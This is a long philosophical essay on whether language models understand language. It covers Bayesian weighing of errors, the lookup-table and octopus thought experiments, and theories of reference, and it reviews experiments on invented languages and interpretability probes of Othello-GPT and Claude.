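Hardly anyone would deny that people understand things, and Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. But the argument needs the more specific premise that people understand the subject they are talking about, and someone can be intelligent in general without understanding that subject. Marín's participant gave a wrong account of CRISPR and presumably did not understand it. Teachers draw similar conclusions when they mark exams.

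The argument therefore needs examples of people who understand what they get wrong. There are plenty, including the many people who fall for the trick question about Moses and the ark. But a list of human errors is not enough, because some errors do come from a lack of understanding.

### How much one error proves

If only some errors reveal a lack of understanding, an error can still be evidence of it without being proof. We can use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities when new evidence comes in, to calculate how much weight an error should carry. The numbers below are invented.

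Suppose that we think a system is equally likely to understand a topic or not, so the probability of each is 0.5. We ask it a question. If it understands the topic, it has a 0.3 probability of making a certain error. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.6. It makes the error. The probability that it understands is now

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 ÷ 0.45 = 1/3

If a system is as likely to have understanding as not, and a given error has a probability of 0.3 in systems with understanding and 0.6 in systems without it, then one such error lowers the probability that the system understands from one-half to one-third. If the error were equally likely in both kinds of system, the probability would stay at one-half, whether the error rate was 0.3 or 0.6. An error that is common among systems without understanding is therefore evidence against a particular system's understanding only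 if it is less common among systems with understanding.

Human error affects the 0.3, the probability that a system with understanding makes this error. Someone who thinks such a system would never make the error would set this probability to zero, and a single error would then prove that the system does not understand. But people who understand a topic sometimes make the error anyway, so zero is too low, at least for people. A critic can accept this and still say that the error is twice as likely without understanding, which leaves the one-third result unchanged.

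Correct answers are evidence too, and the evidence accumulates. With the same invented numbers, each error halves the odds that the system understands. Each correct answer multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75. If the questions are independent of each other, the results are:

| Result | Probability that the system understands |
|---|---|
| No questions yet | 50% |
| One question, answered wrongly | 33% |
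| One question, answered correctly | 64% |
| Ten questions, six answered wrongly | 13% |
| Ten questions, three answered wrongly | 86% |

Pointing out that people make errors too therefore doesn't refute an argument from the *rate* of errors. That argument can also favour the models. Chen and colleagues mention in passing that hallucination is becoming less common. If the critic's assumptions are correct, a system that is right more often is more likely to understand, so this remark may help Chen and colleagues' case more than their comparison with people does.

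Real error rates are harder to interpret. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch, but users miss the errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. People could therefore think models are improving faster than they are. The questions also may not be independent. A model that has learned one misconception may get six related questions wrong because of it, and counting these as six separate pieces of evidence would exaggerate the case against the model.

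A commenter on Leiter Reports argues that we should expect more of models because they have far more memory, data and computing power than any person. He likens the claim that they have matched human intelligence to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. On this view, the 0.3 in the calculation is too high for a system that has read so much. Chen and colleagues could reply that wide reading helps little with obscure birthdays and dissertation titles. The commenter's objection is stronger for errors about things that the training data covered thousands of times.

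### Errors that people would not make

A single error can be much stronger evidence against understanding if it is of a kind that people with understanding almost never make. Suppose the probability of such an error is 0.01 for a speaker who understands and 0.2 for one who doesn't. One error then lowers the probability of understanding from 50% to about 5%. In this case, evidence about people helps the critic, because it shows that the error is rare among those who understand.

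Cottrell gives an example from Gary Smith, a statistician who asked chatbots to draw a possum and label some of its body parts. Cottrell says that in early 2026 they could draw the possum but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for instance. Cottrell attributes this to the models' lack of experience outside text. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, thinks it was probably an engineering problem, because developers had often trained the language and image parts separately and joined them afterwards. If so, the mistake came from a poor connection between the parts and is weaker evidence about what the language model understands.

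Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a more systematic example in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply they published in *Nature*. They cite a study by Loru and colleagues (2025) in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to give confident verdicts even when uncertainty was stated in the material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical tests in which models gave correct answers although key information was missing. We would worry more about a doctor who diagnosed a patient correctly from a scan she had never seen than about one who misread the scan.

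These findings are better evidence than a collection of mistakes because they are about how models respond to uncertainty in general, but they come from particular models and tasks. On the trivia and life-expectancy questions in Michael and colleagues' study, models were overconfident in ways similar to people. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner report in the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that as models become more capable, they tend to approach human performance and error patterns on many reasoning tasks.

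Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) offer Chen and colleagues a different defence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to combine abilities beyond any person's with mistakes that few people would make, because it works so differently from a brain. An image program that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, who fall for optical illusions that might look ridiculous to a creature immune to them. On this view, we cannot use human data to estimate how often a machine with understanding would make a strange error, and the 0.01 in the example may be much too low.

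On this defence, if an odd failure proves little because the machine is so unlike us, an impressive success also proves less than it would in a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this, and warn against inferring broad ability from a good score on an IQ test. This is less of a problem for Chen and colleagues than for someone who relies on a single test, because they argue from many kinds of task. According to Erika Johnson, in the university's account of their commentary, they look for increasingly demanding evidence, from ordinary conversation up to expert work in several fields. But they still have to show that success across those fields is as strong evidence of ability in a machine as it would be in a person.

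### The lookup table

Chen and colleagues point out that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines the same way. In his comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that the same behavior doesn't mean the same thing in a machine. He uses a thought experiment that Ned Block made famous in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*.

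In a thought experiment, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine for an hour. Beforehand, an enormous team has written down every sensible conversation that could fit into that time. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The team could include a few convincing false memories. The judge would see intelligent conversation and human-looking mistakes, although the machine would only be looking up replies. In the first part of their introduction, Millière and Buckner (2024) say philosophers generally agree that such a machine would not be intelligent.

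Nobody could build the table. Even if the judge chose from only ten possible messages at each of 80 turns, it would need 10⁸⁰ conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the visible universe. Maudlin says this is beside the point, because the example only has to show that good behaviour is possible in principle without intelligence.

Maudlin concludes that we are entitled to consider how a system was made. Shoppers can usually recognize real fruit at a glance. If they learn that skilled people have been making imitation fruit and may have put some on the shelves, they should no longer trust a glance, and nobody would call this a bias against the imitations. Similarly, Maudlin thinks conversation is good evidence of intelligence in an unaided human and would be fairly good evidence in an alien that had evolved, but is much weaker evidence in a program that engineers built to produce human-sounding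 text.

The principle is sound, and it fits the Bayesian calculation. Training on human writing makes human-sounding output more likely whether or not a model understands, so that output is weaker evidence of understanding. Block's position also does not require a machine to work like a person. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". He rules out the table because of the kind of process it uses, not simply because it is unlike a human brain.

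Chen and colleagues' best reply is that language models are not lookup tables. A table can return only what somebody put into it, so Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that the test is how a system handles inputs it has never seen. Block's imagined team avoids this test by storing every possible conversation, but by Morris and colleagues' estimate of capacity, a real model cannot store even most of its training text word for word. Millière and Buckner treat the lookup table as a hypothesis to test, and conclude that models sometimes reproduce their training data but can also combine patterns from it into something new.

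Tests of a model's intelligence need care because neural networks can memorize the labels of millions of examples, even when the labels are random and there is no rule to learn. If a test question was in the training data, a correct answer may be no better evidence of intelligence than one from a student who found the answer key online.

When another commenter asked whether good enough performance could ever persuade him by itself, Maudlin said no, because of the lookup table. He added that language models prove an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller than the universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. The lookup table shows that performance is not conclusive, but that doesn't tell us what is going on inside a system that works differently.

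The same distinction answers part of Salvaggio's (2026) criticism in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He traces Chen and colleagues' claim to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by the roles they play in a system. But functionalists don't have to infer intelligence from behaviour alone. They can deny that the lookup table is intelligent, because it has no inner states that play the roles of beliefs or reasons, and still think that some other machine might understand.

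### What we know about how people and models work

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* in April 2026, Vannacci argued that Chen and colleagues had compared human intelligence and language models as if both were black boxes. The letter points out that human intelligence is a natural phenomenon that gave us the concept of intelligence, and that we do not yet fully know how it works. Engineers designed language models, however, and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do without supposing that they understand anything, and that to establish general intelligence, someone would have to show that the known mechanism could not fully account for a model's behaviour.

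In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, Vannacci accepts that it is often hard to trace how a model reached a particular output. But he says a system whose design and training objective we know is complex rather than mysterious. Our ignorance about the details of human thought, he adds, doesn't entitle us to say we don't know how our own machines work.

Leon Bergen, who wrote the commentary with three others, gives a different account in Johnson's article, saying of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful". Engineers know the rule that adjusts a model's weights, but they don't know in any detail what the adjusted weights do. Breeders can select horses for speed without knowing how a horse's heart or muscles work. Similarly, we can know that pretraining rewards token prediction without knowing what a network has to compute to predict well.

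Vannacci's test would also be too strict even if we knew every detail. A pocket calculator's circuits fully explain its behaviour, but it still adds. If a complete account of the brain one day explained every sentence a person speaks, we would not conclude that nobody had ever understood anything. Vannacci could reply that human understanding is our original example of understanding, so neuroscience would explain it without showing that it doesn't exist. That is a reasonable answer for humans, but it means that a full mechanical explanation is compatible with understanding, so having one for a language model would not be enough to show that the model lacks understanding.

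## Understanding as linking words to things

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that a model's words refer to nothing. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes. It defines meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes people use expressions for. This relation is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent. One pair might join "Open the window!" to the speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. The paper defines understanding as getting from *e* to *i*.

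An expression also has a standing meaning, which stays the same wherever people use it. The standing meaning of "It's cold in here" is about temperature, but the speaker may want someone to close the window. A listener works out the standing meaning, then uses what she knows about the speaker and the situation to guess the intent. Bender and Koller warn against confusing intent with truth, since speakers can be mistaken.

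### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Eventually it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as though it were B.

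At first the octopus may fool A, because much of the conversation is small talk and a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks how B would improve it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it couldn't build the catapult even if it had the materials. But B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about similar-sounding things, so the octopus sends that. A may well accept the reply, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.

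Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has no idea what she means and cannot help. Bender and Koller say that the octopus would have given itself away at this point if the bear had not eaten A first.

The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
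2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. A system cannot learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

More text would not help, since the octopus can already listen for as long as it likes. Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on a large public website, without ever showing it what a program does, and then asking it to run one. They agree that this would be an unfair test, and they argue that it is unfair because the training data leave out what the model would need.

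In the story, the octopus also eventually says something that exposes it. As a prediction about language models, this has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", a sum they argued was beyond any pure language model. Current chatbots can do both easily. Later models could also add small numbers after pretraining alone. This matters because Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained to predict text, and they could say that post-training takes a chatbot outside it.

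A system might give good advice about bears without its words being connected to bears, so the failed prediction does not refute the premises. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute the first premise in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They point out that many meaningful words and phrases do not refer to any object. We understand "justice" and "aphid-sized accordion", though such an accordion has probably never existed. We can even reason about a perpetual motion machine, which cannot exist.

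Reference doesn't seem to settle the meaning of ordinary words either. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of printed paper, but if a country issued stamps made of glass, or stamps larger than a house for very big parcels, we would still recognise them as stamps. Piantadosi and Hill think we can do this because we know how stamps relate to paying, letters and delivery. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. So if a model has learned that people pay for stamps and stick them on letters to have the letters delivered, it has learned part of what "stamp" means.

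They also doubt the third premise. Human concepts shaped the text that people wrote, so a learner might be able to infer the concepts from the text, as physicists can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Researchers can investigate whether models do this by examining what is inside them.

The theory is less convincing as an account of how words refer to particular things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) object in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the same structure can fit many different subjects. For example, the logical rule for "and" says that "A and B" is true only when A and B are both true. An electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with a high output voltage only when both inputs are high, but nobody thinks the voltages are about truth. Their example is about logic, but the problem is more obvious with names. Two people with very similar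 lives could have nearly the same relations to everything else we know about, and their names would still refer to different people.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, alongside relations, that is important for some concepts and not for others. In their view, the octopus knows something about coconuts, though less than A does. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that a model's words have no meaning at all, but it leaves open whether "Canberra" in a model's answer refers to the city.

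### Referring to things one knows little about

Many philosophers think that people can refer to something without knowing much about it. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this view, called externalism, to language models. They compare two cases. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In the other, a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence.

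Luke has only just heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, from a one-sentence article that wrongly credited him with the proof, which was Kurt Gödel's. Everything of substance that Luke believes about Peano is therefore false, and his description fits Gödel. We would still say that Luke has made a mistake about Peano rather than said something true about Gödel, whereas the ants have not made a mistake about anyone.

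On the externalist account, Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history. Someone gave Peano the name, other people picked it up from them, and a chain of uses led to the article and then to Luke. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who developed this account, gave the example of someone who has heard of Richard Feynman but knows only that he was a physicist or something like that. This person may not remember where he heard the name, but he can still use it to refer to Feynman.

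Hilary Putnam made a similar point about kinds of things. Many people know nothing that would distinguish an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so "beech" must still refer to beeches when she uses it. Putnam thought such speakers rely on experts to settle which trees the word covers.

People can still refer to someone by name after they forget where they learned the name, mix up the facts attached to it, or forget everything but the name itself. So even if a model knows nothing true about Adam Kalai, its use of "Kalai" may still refer to him. The same is true if the model has never met him, because most people who talk about him haven't met him either.

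This undermines the inference from the second premise. A model's training text is more than a collection of shapes, because people used its words to talk about things. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history of use connects the words to people, cities and trees, whether or not the model can find out about the connection. Bender and Koller could still say that the model has not *learned* the connection. But Luke hasn't learned the history of "Peano" either, and he can still use the name to refer to Peano.

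### Does a model belong to the chain?

The ants example shows that producing the right shape is not enough to refer to something. A speaker must also be connected in the right way to the word's chain of use, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model is. Mandelkern and Linzen do not settle the question, though they think a chatbot looks much more like Luke than like the ants.

The main difficulty is Kripke's condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. If Kripke hears of Napoleon and names his pet aardvark "Napoleon", his use of the name refers to the aardvark, even though he got it from people talking about the emperor.

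Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that language models fail this condition. They argue that intentions settle the meaning of ordinary words too. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is a baseball bat, as everyone else can see. Most of us would judge that Sita has said something false, and this makes sense only if "bat" meant the animal, as she intended. The intention can be unconscious, as long as her concept of the animal led her to say the word.

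According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has no such concept behind its words, only information about which tokens tend to follow which others. The same kind of network can learn from brain scans or protein structures, and nothing in its calculations shows whether its data are words, scans or proteins. When a chatbot says that a bat is a mammal, we read "bat" as the animal because that reading is useful to us. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz" meaning and compare it to the meaning we might read into an ant trail.

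Some of their evidence is weaker than their general point. They say that a model stores one vector, or list of numbers, for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true at the first step in a transformer, but the network then adjusts each word's representation to fit the words before it. Rhee (2026) notes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that models can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. A model may therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, at least when the context makes clear which is meant.

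The anotherpanacea blog post *Denotation Without Answerability* raises a broader objection. No single step in a model's processing seems to contain an intention, but neither does a single neuron firing, and people still have intentions. As with Vannacci's test, describing the mechanism does not settle the question.

Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that training passes reference from human text to a model's output, for names and many general terms, even assuming that models have no mental states like ours. He offers a reading of Kripke's condition that requires only that a speaker not intend to use the name differently, which a model without intentions would satisfy. The ants' trail would still not refer, because it does not come from anyone's earlier use of the name.

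Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, finds this reading too weak. If a friend mentioned Barack Obama several times and then told us that she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would doubt that she had been talking about the former president. But Green agrees with Koch that a model's words refer, because he separates what words mean in a language from what a speaker means by them. Someone who knows a little Swahili grammar might say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "the dog barks". The words are still about a dog, and the sentence may be true.

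Green argues that language models are at least as sensitive to grammar as this speaker, so their words have the usual meanings too. He thinks Bender and her colleagues were wrong to infer a lack of meaning from a lack of communicative intent. Koch has since defended his own account against Green's. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication but holds that its output can still be meaningful and true or false.

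Green's distinction seems to remove much of the disagreement. The Swahili words refer to a dog, but the speaker is not telling anyone about a dog. Likewise, "Canberra" in a chatbot's answer can refer to Canberra even if the chatbot isn't trying to tell anyone about the city. It is therefore probably too strong to claim that a model's words refer to nothing when those words have an established use. Whether the model *itself* refers to anything depends on whether it has intentions. Bender and Koller built intentions into their definition of meaning, so under that definition we cannot settle the reference claim separately from the intent claim.

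Mandelkern and Linzen point out that young children refer to things without any clear idea of a language community or of their own place in it. If a model must intend to follow its community's usage to refer to things, that intention shouldn't have to be more sophisticated than a child's. A critic can accept this and still deny that models have even so simple an intention.

### Libraries and librarians

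Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that language models are like libraries, a technology for passing on what people have written. A library contains millions of words that refer to things, but the library itself doesn't refer to anything. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him because the biographer did, even if the page blew into the photocopier by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning.

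Unlike photocopiers, models also write new sentences. To show how a new sentence could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because both the name and the structure around it come from people. A program that picked single words at random might occasionally print a sentence, but Lederman and Mahowald think that sentence would be meaningless, like a pattern left in sand by the wind.

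They group language models with the name-swapping program. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, but would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. This account allows for hallucinations. A model that outputs that Shakespeare was born in 2023 has made a false statement about Shakespeare, just as the name-swapping program made one about Obama.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy keeps the author's meaning only because the machine doesn't change the text. They also imagine a community that uses the same sentences as English speakers but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would have the same weights and output as one trained on English, so they argue that the model doesn't respond to whether the text is intelligible.

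That may be a problem for Lederman and Mahowald's account of new sentences, but it does not show that the words fail to refer. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but each group's word would have referred to the liquid on its own planet. If so, models with identical weights can also use the same word to refer to different things.

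Invented names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up a new name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played an important part in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed when the Terror ended. They take Starlight to be Robespierre. The training text presumably never used "Marion Starlight" for him, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from that text.

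Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation may be that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives that theory some weight should count the example as some evidence that models have intentions, which would make them more like librarians. But the new name might instead get its reference from the description around it, whose words do have a history. The quoted facts also loosely fit Saint-Just, an ally of Robespierre who sat on the same committee and died the same day. Better evidence would come from asking many more questions about Starlight and checking whether the answers consistently fit one man.

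An error can leave a name referring to nothing when the name itself is made up. GPT-4o, for example, invented a title for Kalai's dissertation, and no dissertation had that title. The rest of its sentence was still about a real person and his real dissertation, which is why we can say that the title is wrong. People also make up titles without realizing it, for instance when they confidently recommend a book.

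### Models trained on images

Many current models train on images as well as text, so the second premise of the octopus argument is not true of them. Bender and Koller anticipated this. They imagined giving a model a large collection of text and, separately, a collection of unlabelled photographs, then asking it how many dogs in a picture were jumping. It would fail because nothing in its training connected the word "dog" with the animals in the photographs. But they accepted that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with pictures, to the extent that the pairs reflected what people were trying to communicate.

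Developers now train models on such pairs, and the models can answer questions about photographs. In her May 2026 essay of "frequently unasked questions", Bender conceded that some of these models may meet her definition of understanding in a very thin way. A photograph with the caption "coconut" connects the word to how coconuts look, but gives little indication of why anyone would mention one. Under Bender and Koller's definition, a listener has to recover that purpose. Piantadosi and Hill also think image-trained models lack important parts of meaning, including knowledge of the goals that lead people to use words as they do.

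Externalists doubt that reference requires images. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages from his brain. He gradually learns to use it and one day writes "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our language community and can refer to things he has never seen.

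Izzy may be a misleading comparison for language models because he is a person. We readily assume that he wants to leave and means what he writes, but critics deny that a model wants anything or means what it writes. A similar problem affects an argument by the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who used the writings of blind and Deafblind people to argue that no particular sense is necessary for forming concepts. Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, objects that comparing these people to language models dehumanises them, since they have inner lives and relationships and Agüera y Arcas cannot show that the models do. His claim about the senses may still be right. Helen Keller learned words without sight or hearing, but her teacher spelled them into her hand, so her case doesn't show that a learner can do without any contact with the world.

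The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière propose a different test, which Rhee summarises. They think a system can refer without direct contact with the world, but not through relations between words alone. Its internal states must carry information about things outside it, and a history of selection must have given those states that function. For example, a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, and someone built the thermometer to measure it. According to Lederman and Mahowald, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested in an earlier version of their paper that post-training with human ratings could supply this kind of history, because raters reward answers that are true of the world.

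On this account, what the training rewards matters more than whether it includes photographs. A model trained only on text could meet this standard if raters had corrected its statements about Canberra, while a model trained on millions of captioned pictures could fail if its training had not selected internal states for accuracy. Lederman and Mahowald object that base models also seem to write meaningful sentences, although no human has rated their answers. Those sentences can get their meaning from the history of the words, which the model inherits. Post-training may explain how a model's internal states could come to be about the city and not just the word.

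## Abstraction as opposed to surface statistics

The surface claim is that a language model learns which words tend to appear near which others and nothing more abstract. Researchers can test this more directly than whether a model's words refer to anything, because a model that has learned abstractions should sometimes produce different outputs from one that hasn't.

The simplest surface statistics are counts of which word follows which. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon produced text from them by hand. He opened a book at random, read until he came to a particular word, wrote down the word after it, and looked for that new word elsewhere. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) quotes the result, which begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Counting longer sequences doesn't help much, because most of them are too rare. For example, when Williamson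 wrote, a Google search found no page with the words "tickled an echidna". People who claim that language models learn only surface statistics must therefore mean something broader than these counts.

Surface statistics are patterns in wording, such as which tokens occur together, in what order and in what kinds of sentence. An abstraction is a representation that stays the same when only the wording changes, changes when the thing described changes, and can guide the output in unfamiliar cases. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a prompt whose familiar wording suggests one answer and whose content suggests another.

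*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026) gives a small example with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". In ordinary text, 11 would nearly always come next, but anyone who notices that the first two answers are one too high will write 12. The base version of Llama 3 70B also answered 12.

The line between abstraction and surface statistics isn't sharp, and a model may learn abstractions because they help it predict text. Williamson asks readers to guess a missing symbol in a proof from a geometry textbook. A reader who follows the geometry can be almost certain of the symbol, but knowing only how proofs usually sound isn't enough for that. He concludes that a system very good at predicting tokens must have some sort of understanding. That goes too far, since a model that had memorized the textbook could fill the gap too. But following the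 geometry would also help with proofs the model had never seen, so training can reward it.

### Writing in invented languages

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) tested the surface-statistics claim with invented languages. The researchers described each language's rules in English, without sample answers, and chose rules whose correct outputs would look very unlike ordinary text. They tested seven rules on five models: GPT-4o, OLMo 2 32B, a base version of Llama 3 70B, and Qwen3 32B with and without step-by-step reasoning, counted as two models. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each model, or 1,750 in all.

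Three of the prompts asked for a story of about 20 sentences. The first asked for it in English. The second also asked for English but listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as QJ and VX. The third gave the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for the story in that language. The table shows the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list.

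| Model | English, no list | English, with list | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen, without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama (base) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

(For the first three models, the researchers removed text that wasn't part of the story.)

If the models had merely echoed unusual letters from the prompt, the last two columns would be similar. They differ widely for four of the models, and only Llama's difference could easily be due to chance. But the measure counts letter pairs, so nonsense would score as well as a story.

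Two more rules required an extra, irrelevant verb ending in *-qw* in every clause. One version added that this verb should feel random. All five models then chose pairs of verbs that were less similar in meaning, although verbs in the same sentence are usually related. They often followed the rest of the rule badly. For example, GPT-4o put the ending on the wrong verb when it wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly".

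The last two rules were translations with an answer key. In one, the models translated between two invented languages that used the same endings for different tenses. The ending *-qw* marked the past in the first language and the future in the second, so copying it would change the meaning. The other rule turned English into a code of digits and punctuation. "Her mother's cat was happy" works out like this:

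| English | Code | How the rules produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Her | 354 | pronoun (3), female (5), possessive (4) |
| mother's | 756 | parent (7), female (5), possessive (6) |
| cat | 8 | cat (8) |
| was happy | 95! | to be (9), past (5), positive feeling (!) |

The sentence becomes 354075608095!- when zeros replace the spaces and a dash replaces the full stop. The models also had to translate "His cat's father was sad", which reverses the relationship.

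On the translation between invented languages, all five models came closer to the answer than random strings did. That is easy to do, because the answer reuses a name and some verb roots from the prompt. On the number code, most models did very badly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity to the right answer was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. But some outputs matched the answer exactly. The full answer has 26 characters, and picking each one at random from ten digits and three punctuation marks would produce it about once in 10²⁹ tries. A single exact match is better evidence than many outputs that only beat random strings.

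The models might still have seen the puzzles before. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. Only one turned up, a paraphrase of the rule that zero stands for a space, on unrelated pages about embroidery software and web links. They also tested a program that relies only on surface statistics. It finds the longest part of a prompt that occurs in a collection and predicts the next token from what followed it there. In 12 trials, the program's top prediction was part of the correct answer only once, and it was out of order. The researchers couldn't search the private training data of GPT-4o or Qwen, so they can't rule out exposure, but it seems unlikely.

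Zimmerman and colleagues say that their results refute a strong version of the stochastic parrot argument, in which surface patterns in text explain everything a model does. They don't claim to have shown reasoning or human-like understanding, and they don't identify the abstractions that the models used. They need only show some outputs that surface patterns can't plausibly explain, and the exact translations seem to meet that standard. They also extend their conclusion to base models, but this is less secure because Llama, the only base model they tested, gave the weakest results.

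### Evidence from inside models

Some critics would not accept any output as evidence of abstraction. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that "reasoning" is only a feature of the output's format. One of its reasons is that a model just applies the same function repeatedly to a growing text. This correctly describes how the text grows, but leaves open what the function computes at each step. Researchers have to look inside the network to find that out.

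An early example is Othello-GPT, a small model from 2022 trained only on sequences of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. It learned to produce legal moves, and the researchers wanted to know whether it was keeping track of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this question with a story in which something outside your window has been listening to your Othello games and starts calling out legal moves. You look outside and find two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid, showing the exact position of your game. You would conclude that the listener was keeping track of the board.

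To look for such a grid, the researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the board position from the model's internal activity. It succeeded, but a probe can find information that the model never uses. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they checked for this by altering the model's activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports.

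Later work found that the Othello model represents the board more simply, recording each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that adding one list of numbers to the activity at each layer was enough to change how the model represented a square. This is strong evidence that predicting sequences can produce an internal model of the thing the sequences describe. But Othello is a small game with exact rules, unlike most of what people write about.

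Lindsey and colleagues, who found the familiar-name signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also looked for abstractions in that model. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. The researchers traced a path through features for Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not explain. But the tracing also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using an association and a two-step inference at the same time.

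The researchers found a representation even less tied to wording when they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and many of the same features were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. They had to activate the new features about six times as strongly as normal, so the experiment is better evidence of what these features can do than of how much they usually contribute.

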